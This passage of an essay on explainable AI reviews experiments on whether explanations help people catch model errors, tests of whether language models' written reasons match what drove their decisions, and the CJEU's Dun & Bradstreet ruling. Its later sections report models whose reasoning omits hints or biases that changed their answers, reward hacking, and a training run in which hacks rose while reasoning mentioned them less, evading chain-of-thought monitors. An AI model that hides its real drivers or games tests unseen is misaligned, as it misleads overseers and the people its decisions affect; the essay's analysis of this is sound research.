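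DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use, but their study supports a weaker conclusion. The saliency maps suggested that the letters might matter, but the swap confirmed it, and anyone who suspected the letters could have run that test without a map. Maps that highlighted only the lungs would have been poor evidence that the networks were sound, because explanations often miss planted shortcuts that nobody is looking for.

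On this evidence, a hospital or lender should decide whether to use a model mainly from validation results, and use explanations to choose what else to test. For example, the first Epic model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders near the top of a list of drivers could have asked whether the alerts came too late to be useful, and a test of their timing could have answered that.

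Explanations matter more when outcomes take a long time to arrive. A hospital knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but a lender may wait years to find out how its loans perform in a recession. Before making the loans, a lender that knows its model relies heavily on current income can calculate how the scores would change if many customers lost their jobs, although this won't show how many of them would default.

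Validation also does little to help an applicant contest a particular decision, even if the lender's model passed every test in the plan.

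## Experiments with people who receive explanations

An applicant has to decide whether a refusal was wrong before contesting it. An explanation helps if people who read it get better at telling wrong results from right ones. Many studies measure something else, such as whether people like the explanation or trust the model more after reading it. More trust can do harm, because people may then accept more of the model's mistakes.

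Researchers call accepting a model's wrong results over-reliance and rejecting its right ones under-reliance. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, and overall accuracy may hide this. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer rejects 10 of the right results and accepts 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the officer rejects 4 right results and accepts 16 wrong ones. The officer's accuracy is 80% both times, although under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose.

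| | Right results accepted | Wrong results rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

The officer makes more correct decisions with explanations but catches only 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. The lender could also get 80 correct decisions by following the model every time, without paying anyone to review its results. An experiment therefore has to include wrong results from the model and count separately how often people reject them.

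### The FCA experiment on credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults. Four of the six researchers worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. The FCA published the study as a research note that expresses the researchers' own views.

Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card. They read a profile of themselves, which they were to treat as true, and a letter from the lender with its decision and an explanation. Then they accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for each correct answer. Everyone judged the same five applications, but chance determined which of four kinds of explanation a participant saw:

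- The list of available data gave every item that the algorithm could have used, its source and the average for past applicants. It did not reveal which items the algorithm had used.
- The feature explanation gave only the features that the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- The combination added sources and averages to the feature explanation.
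- The combination with a rule also contained the exact rule that had produced the decision.

The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers built from real credit files to predict missed payments. Two of the five decisions, an approval and a refusal, were right, and the other three were wrong refusals. In one, the lender's data contained a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile. In another, the tree used only debt collection accounts and did not use favourable facts such as an income of £180,000. In the last, it used several features but did not use an income of £280,000.

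The table gives the results for the list of available data and, for the other explanations, the difference from those results in percentage points. Differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

| | List of available data | Feature explanation | Combination | Combination with a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
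| Right approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The list of available data did best overall, but only because of its results on the two refusals with faulty logic. Belton and colleagues write that the list made people worse at identifying wrong data, but the effect was small, since more than nine in ten people caught the wrong data whichever explanation they saw. The overall score gives equal weight to five invented cases, so the feature explanation might do slightly better at a lender whose mistakes mostly come from wrong records.

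Every group received an explanation, so the experiment compares the four kinds with each other and cannot show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

### Why more detail might have hurt

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that a wrong entry was easier to find in the feature explanation because the explanation had fewer rows than the list of available data. They point out that this advantage could reverse if an algorithm used many features.

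Their other hypothesis is that people who see the decision logic check whether the lender followed it rather than whether it makes sense. Given the formula, the refused applicant in the example could confirm that the score is below the threshold and accept the refusal without asking whether one late payment should lower the score so much.

The exact rule provides the best evidence for this. Adding it to the combination reduced correct judgements by 12 points for the refusal based on one feature, 5 points for the refusal that ignored relevant features and 2 points for the refusal based on wrong data. For the decisions that were right, it made no significant difference. However, the experiment was not designed to find out how people used the information, and the main result has another possible reason. Everyone could see the applicant's income in the profile, but the list of available data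 also put it next to an average of £43,166, which reminded one group how unusual it was. The other letters left income out whenever the algorithm had not used it.

The invented cases limit the conclusions in other ways. A refusal counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of missed payments, and nobody could observe whether the applicant repaid. The applicant with an income of £280,000 had also paid late, repaid only 2% of their credit and used 80% of their limit, so a participant who accepted that refusal was not obviously careless.

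The experiment also included no incorrect approval. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal, without reading further, would have scored 80%. About 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so they did not follow this strategy. But that case was easy, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit. A less obvious correct refusal would have helped to show whether the list of available data made people better at recognising faulty logic or only more inclined to challenge refusals.

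### Feeling informed and judging well

People who saw more of the algorithm's workings felt more confident and made worse judgements on average. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), participants rated how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong. This rating measures willingness to speak up rather than belief that one's judgements are correct, so someone could give a high rating and still miss an error.

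The gap is clearer in the share of participants who felt they had enough information. That share rose from 62% to 78% when the letter included the rule, while correct judgements fell by 7 points.

People did learn more about what the algorithm did, and the share who could identify the most important feature rose from 67% to about 85%. But they were less likely to object when it did something unreasonable, and fewer understood its role. The letters stated that the algorithm only helped staff find risky applications and would not refuse anyone by itself. Only 46% of those given the list of available data chose the correct description of that process, compared with about 34% of those given the rule.

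A lender that surveyed its customers would probably have chosen the letter with the rule, because the customers who received it were the most likely to feel they had enough information.

### Readable models and flat prices

Similar problems can arise when people see the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features. Some participants saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Both versions of the model predicted the same prices for nearly all the flats, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

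People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. Following the model would have helped them on ordinary flats, where it was more accurate than they were.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

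That flat was invented and had no true price. The test also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients estimated its price less accurately than people who saw only predictions, and people who had no model did better than either group.

The later experiments suggest this happened because the coefficients distracted people from the flat itself. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual flats, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. The fourth experiment is the stronger evidence because it directly compared people who saw the message with people who didn't.

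These results don't contradict the case for readable models in medicine. A doctor can examine the pneumonia model's terms one at a time and find the asthma term before anyone uses the model on patients. The people estimating flat prices were trying to reach a price rather than find faults in the model, and the coefficients gave them more to read.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Clinicians know more about their patients than these participants knew about New York flats, so they might be better at using an explanation to notice a model's mistake. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart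 failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, they received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice.

| Advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the explanations recovered only about 2 of them. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have been more accurate without the model.

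In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A doctor who sees a highlighted area on an X-ray still has to work out whether that area is related to the disease and whether the model was right to weight it so heavily.

A hospital could easily miss this kind of harm if it looked only at average accuracy. Suppose the model's advice is biased for one patient in ten. With explanations, accuracy would fall by 9.1 points for those patients and rise by 4.4 points for the rest, so average accuracy would still rise by about 3 points.

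The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only 8 (15.7%) of the studies it covered. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without a model, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and the surgeons may have improved with practice anyway.

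The most favourable recent trial used written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases. One group had no help, and the other three received one of the following from GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Those given step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

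But the groups did not receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasons and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, the results still favoured the step-by-step reasons. When they instead kept only the cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasons had no significant effect, but this excluded cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

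Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons help doctors spot and correct errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not show this clearly. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time, the diagnosis with almost no explanation 30.6% of the time, and the top diagnosis in the ranked list 80.0% of the time. These percentages come from only a few cases, and not always the same ones. The ranked-list result is still concerning, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, and here the list seems to have had the opposite effect.

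Some experiments that found a benefit from explanations could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded clinicians to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI partly because they choose to save effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

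Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot study. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path did not measurably reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. It did in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because following the path takes far less effort than solving a maze of that size. The same path written out as "left, up, right" was no better than no explanation. In a version that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people tried it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

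This is good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a maze path, unlike most explanations of machine-learning models, lets people verify the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right. Attributions and saliency maps can be correct even when the model's result is wrong, so checking the refused applicant's −12.5 for late payments would not show whether the lender made a mistake.

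One case in the FCA experiment resembled the maze. Participants could compare the debt collection account in the refusal letter with their own profile, and a mismatch proved that the lender had used wrong data. More than 90% challenged the refusal. Far fewer people caught the error when no such comparison could prove it.

An explanation may also help by making people look again at the original material. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training who were trying to understand radiology reports. When both the person and the AI had been wrong, people's judgements shifted towards the right answer after they saw the AI's explanation. The explanation might have prompted them to reread the report and notice something that they and the AI had missed.

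### Trust, fairness and appeals

People who lose in court can appeal, so an explanation might affect whether a wrong ruling is corrected. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants received no explanation, some learned how the AI worked, and others learned how it had reached its recommendation.

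On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected.

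The press release presents this as good news for the perceived legitimacy of courts, but whether it is depends on which appeals people drop. If an explanation discourages appeals against wrong rulings as much as appeals against right ones, more wrong rulings will stand. The reported results cover trust and appeals, not whether people could tell sound rulings from unsound ones. An explanation that works by making people feel respected might work even if it were inaccurate.

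Other studies of perceived fairness have the same limit. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that the gap shrank if the AI gave the parties a hearing or if its decisions were easier to interpret. Pfeuffer reported an online experiment with 929 people in which the strongest predictor of perceived fairness was whether the system had decided in the person's favour. Fairness ratings may therefore depend more on the outcome people received than on how well the system works.

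Little is known about how AI affects real litigants. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people were affected when AI was used to help handle their cases in the UK justice system. Evaluations instead asked the people who operate the systems whether they were satisfied and how much time they had saved.

### Designing an explanation that people can check

None of these experiments tested loan officers or sitting judges at work, so lenders and courts have to rely on results from other people. The studies differ too much to give a single estimate of how much explanations help, but they may help lenders write better letters to applicants they refuse.

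The letter could begin with the recorded facts and their sources: one late payment, reported by a credit agency, and one other open loan. The applicant can check these against their bank statements in a few minutes, and has a reason to challenge the decision if they don't match. It could then list what the lender knew but did not use, as the list of available data partly did. This might prompt the applicant to point out something important. Adding the formula might satisfy more applicants, but the FCA experiment suggests it could make them less likely to question the decision.

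Even with the best letter, applicants would miss many logical faults. Only about half of the participants who had the list of available data challenged the refusal that did not take a very high income into account, and applicants cannot tell whether a 10-point penalty for a late payment matches the real risk. A validator with thousands of repayment records can test that, so it makes little sense to rely on applicants to find such faults.

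For staff who review a model's results, it also seems to matter whether they make their own judgment first. A doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, just as people in the third flat-price experiment recorded their own estimates first. This takes time, and it may also lead doctors to reject some correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research in which making people think harder, for instance by having them wait for the explanation, reduced their acceptance of both wrong and right advice. A warning about unusual cases would be less of a burden, but someone must first define "unusual", and a model can also make errors on patients who look ordinary.

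An organisation can test its own explanations before using them. It would take past cases with known outcomes, insert some errors of the kinds it worries about, and randomly assign people to receive different explanations or none. It would then count how many wrong results and how many right ones people challenge. Belton and colleagues planned for 2,215 people per group to detect a difference of five percentage points. A large lender could recruit that many customers, but a hospital with 35 neurosurgeons would have to run the test with many other hospitals.

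## Tests of the reasons that language models write

A lender can also send an application to a large language model, which reads and produces text, and ask for a decision with reasons. Such reasons are easier to read than a list of SHAP values. The step-by-step reasons that helped the US radiologists came from a language model, GPT-4. But the reasons are also output from the model, and ordinary training does not ensure that they match what determined the decision.

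Drivers are also harder to find in free text. An application letter has no fixed list of features, and its tone, its spelling or the applicant's name might affect the decision as much as the stated income. The same letter can lead to approval in one run and refusal in the next, because the software usually draws each word at random from the probabilities the model computes. A driver is therefore anything in the text that changes how often each decision occurs.

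### Written reasons as claims about drivers

"I recommend refusal because of the late payment" is a claim about a driver. It implies that refusal would be less likely without the late payment, and that factors it leaves out mattered little. Anyone who can run the model can test both claims by editing the letter. Suppose the refusals of one applicant always cite the late payment and never mention gender, and the lender gets these results:

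| Version of the letter | Approvals in 100 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 30 |
| Without the late payment | 33 |
| With a man's name instead of a woman's | 62 |

A difference of 3 approvals could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the late payment mattered. The name mattered a great deal, but the written reasons omitted it.

The test of the stated reason can mislead, though. If the applicant also has a low income, and either fact is enough for a refusal, removing the late payment alone won't change the decision even if the model relies on it. The tester would have to remove both facts and then put each one back separately. If editing an unstated factor changes the decision, that is clearer evidence, as long as the edit changed nothing else.

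Turpin and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023. They added cues to questions, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention the cues.

In an example inspired by that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. In 100 runs, it chose the younger candidate 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the younger candidate 30% of the time. The explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

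### Faithfulness concept by concept

Matton and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measure. They treat a question as a set of concepts, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's symptoms, and give each concept two numbers. The first is its effect on the answers, averaged over the possible edits to that concept. For one edit, the effect is

Σ P(answer after the edit) × ln [ P(answer after the edit) / P(answer before the edit) ]

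where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the edit changes nothing. For the nurses' genders, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The second number is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered, which is 0 for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question.

They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each question. The table shows average faithfulness, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

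| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social bias questions | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical questions | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the individual questions are more informative. One described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food and fluids. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

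Another question asked which of two men, one rich and one poor, was incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and the two GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, which left the question at least as ambiguous, the GPT models often picked one of the men. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their safety training, and their explanations left this out. That omission seems less harmful than hiding a bias against one of the men, but both lower the score in the same way.

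The measure also depends on accurate edits, but GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. For example, deleting the sentence about a patient's mental state will understate the effect of that state if other sentences still suggest it.

### Hints planted in exam questions

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before their final answer, but it can leave out information that changed the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

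Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Young then measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In one method, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, Young searched for keywords and referred only unclear cases to a panel of language models.

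| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
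| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion, presumably because reasoning can mention that opinion and then present the answer as an independent conclusion. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the definition, so a rate for "faithful reasoning" means little without one. Claude's judgements give DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

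The rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and was not clearly related to their size. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer is also much shorter and may omit the hint along with most of the other reasoning. In either case, an applicant who receives only the final answer does not see the acknowledgement.

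### Hiring, loans and diagnoses

Exam hints are conspicuous and artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions about job candidates, loan applicants and prospective students but went unstated, without choosing those factors in advance. A language model read 30 sample cases for each task and suggested factors that might matter. The software then produced two versions of each case, one with a suggested factor and one without it, and seven other models judged both.

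Chance can also flip a decision, so the test compares flips in the two directions. Suppose that among 2,500 loan applications, 220 succeed only with a particular sentence and 130 succeed only without it. If the sentence had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. The test statistic is (220 − 130)² / (220 + 130), or about 23, and it would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter limit because they tested many factors. They reported a factor as unstated if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

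Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debt as too high in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one of them.

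In the hiring task, the unstated effects of gender and race ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 points and favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans. The 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of the effects found across the three tasks, so some of these effects may not be real.

Effects this small are hard to show for one person. If a model approves an applicant in about half of its runs, comparing 50 runs of each version gives a margin of error of about 20 points. The lender would need about 1,400 runs of each to detect a difference of 3.7 points. An auditor can find a bias this small by combining results from thousands of applications.

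Results also depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in female and male versions with the same work history, education and skills. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, whereas the hiring decisions favored female candidates.

But those versions differed in more than gender. The women's résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and the men's words such as "decisive". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models still gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four did when acting as a senior expert. They also had the models write short recommendations, but analysed the adjectives and did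 not check whether the text cited gender. The study therefore identifies gender as a driver of the estimates but does not test the models' stated reasons.

Changing only a name can also be too small an edit to show the effect of gender. *LIBERTy* (2026) presents a set of invented CVs in which gender affects the outcome only through education and work experience. Swapping the name on a finished CV would leave both unchanged.

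*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 mostly small models on edited medical exam questions. The edits changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed a description of severity. One edit replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. After 72.9% of such edits, the written reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same.

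That figure is less worrying than it sounds. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually acceptable. Good reasoning may also not need to mention a patient's sex when it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A poor model can also score well. Meditron-7B had by far the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly.

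Other results from Xu and colleagues are stronger evidence that the written steps had little influence on the answers. Accuracy stayed about the same when the model continued from corrupted steps and when it was asked to answer without any steps. But the question was still visible alongside the corrupted steps, so the model could have solved it again without relying on them.

A clinician can also ask the model which change to the case would alter its answer, make that change and run the model again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses this as a test and classifies how models fail it. Some propose a change too small to alter the answer, and others change far more than necessary.

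### Training pressure on written reasoning

A developer might train a model not to write reasoning the developer dislikes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google measured how mentions of reward hacks changed during the run. Reward hacks are ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

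Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the behaviour had improved greatly when it had got worse.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 hacks for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is measured in words, so most of it may have come from reasoning that discussed hacks less explicitly or more briefly.

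The run was not part of any production model. In a comparable Google run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause.

A bank that fine-tunes a language model to write acceptable refusal letters could create the same problem. If reviewers mark down every letter that mentions an applicant's neighbourhood, the model may stop mentioning the neighbourhood but continue to use it. The bank would have to change the neighbourhood in test applications to find out whether this had happened.

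### Language models trained to be interpretable

All of these tests take the model as it is. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead built Steerling-8B, a language model whose explanations are part of its design (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). For any piece of text it produces, Steerling-8B provides three attributions.

| Attribution | How the software calculates it | Connection with the output |
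| --- | --- | --- |
| Words in the input | It hides one word at a time and records how the output's score changes | A measured effect |
| Concepts | It splits the output's score into a contribution from each concept and a remainder | An exact sum |
| Training data | It finds the training texts that the model represents most similarly | Similarity only |

Hiding a word gives most models an unrealistic input, because they have never seen text with a gap in it. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so it has seen many such gaps. Even so, hiding one word at a time can miss a fact that influences the output. If an application mentions a late payment twice, hiding either mention may change the output little because the other is still visible.

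For the concepts, Madsen and colleagues labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments of training text with a library of over 33,000 topics. The last stage of the model adds up the concepts' contributions:

score of a word = Σ contribution of each concept + remainder

Suppose the word "refuse" scores 3.0, of which 1.8 comes from a concept labelled "missed payments", 0.7 from "existing debt" and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "missed payments" at this stage lowers the score to exactly 1.2. That statement needs no test of faithfulness because it describes the model's own calculation, as with an additive model on tabular data.

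The sum doesn't explain how the earlier layers got from the letter to "missed payments". The label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's contribution would be correct, but the reader would not know that it partly reflected gender, so a lender would still need to swap names and compare the decisions.

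The third attribution is weaker evidence about what drove the output. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the retrieved texts caused it, and removing those texts from the training data might not have changed it.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the gap does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Madsen and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept stage. The concept stage made the models slightly worse, and the difference did not grow as they increased the computing power about a thousandfold. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for models as large as the leading commercial ones.

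### The value of incomplete reasons

Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, think written reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even if it is not fully faithful. A monitor can detect a behaviour without a complete account of the computation if the text usually contains a sign of that behaviour. At the start of Google's training run, the reasoning mentioned almost nine in ten hacks, so a monitor that read it could have caught most of them. This supports their view, although the run also shows that training can make the reasoning less informative.

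The argument works best for tasks that a model can't do without writing out intermediate steps, because those steps must then contain much of what determines the answer. A long calculation may be such a task, but a loan decision or salary estimate usually isn't, because the model can produce one immediately. The small medical models also did just as well without written steps. The reasons that models write for decisions about people are therefore among the most likely to omit a factor that influenced the decision.

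The reasons that language models write can still help an auditor who reads many of them. In the loan experiment, religion appeared as a reason in about one in eight of the flipped decisions. A single letter that gives religion as a reason would justify testing the model on religion, even if no other letter mentioned it.

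## What courts and supervisors accept as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked that company how it had reached its result. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what a company must tell someone about an automated decision.

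The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in high-stakes automated decisions, but it does not define "meaningful".

### The refused phone contract

Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer, called CK in the judgment, a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, so it could hardly explain the refusal. The company argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further information. In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that CK had not received enough information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again.

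The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who thought that the company should disclose at least four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have tested faithfulness by checking whether the formula produced those scores.

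The CJEU put more weight on whether CK could understand the explanation. It ruled that she has a right to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, including which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must meet the requirement even if its calculations are complicated.

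The Court based its reasoning on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons for it. In the consumer experiment on credit refusals, people who saw the exact rule became worse at spotting faulty refusals, which gives some support to the Court's doubts about formulas.

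As an alternative, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the refused applicant, this explanation might read: "A higher income would not have changed our decision. Without your other open loan, you would have scored 20 instead of 15, and we would have approved your application."

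SHAP values would not provide this information, as the example of the three lenders showed, so the lender would have to run the model on the changed data. But the Court did not prescribe a method or say who chooses the changes. A lender could describe the effect of closing a loan and leave out the effect of moving to another district.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. But the Court did not give CK the expert's list of other people's scores or any other way to test the explanation herself. A separate right under the same article lets her check that her own data are correct.

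If a company believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A judge could therefore see the formula and test the explanation against it even if CK could not, though the judge would probably need an expert to make the comparison.

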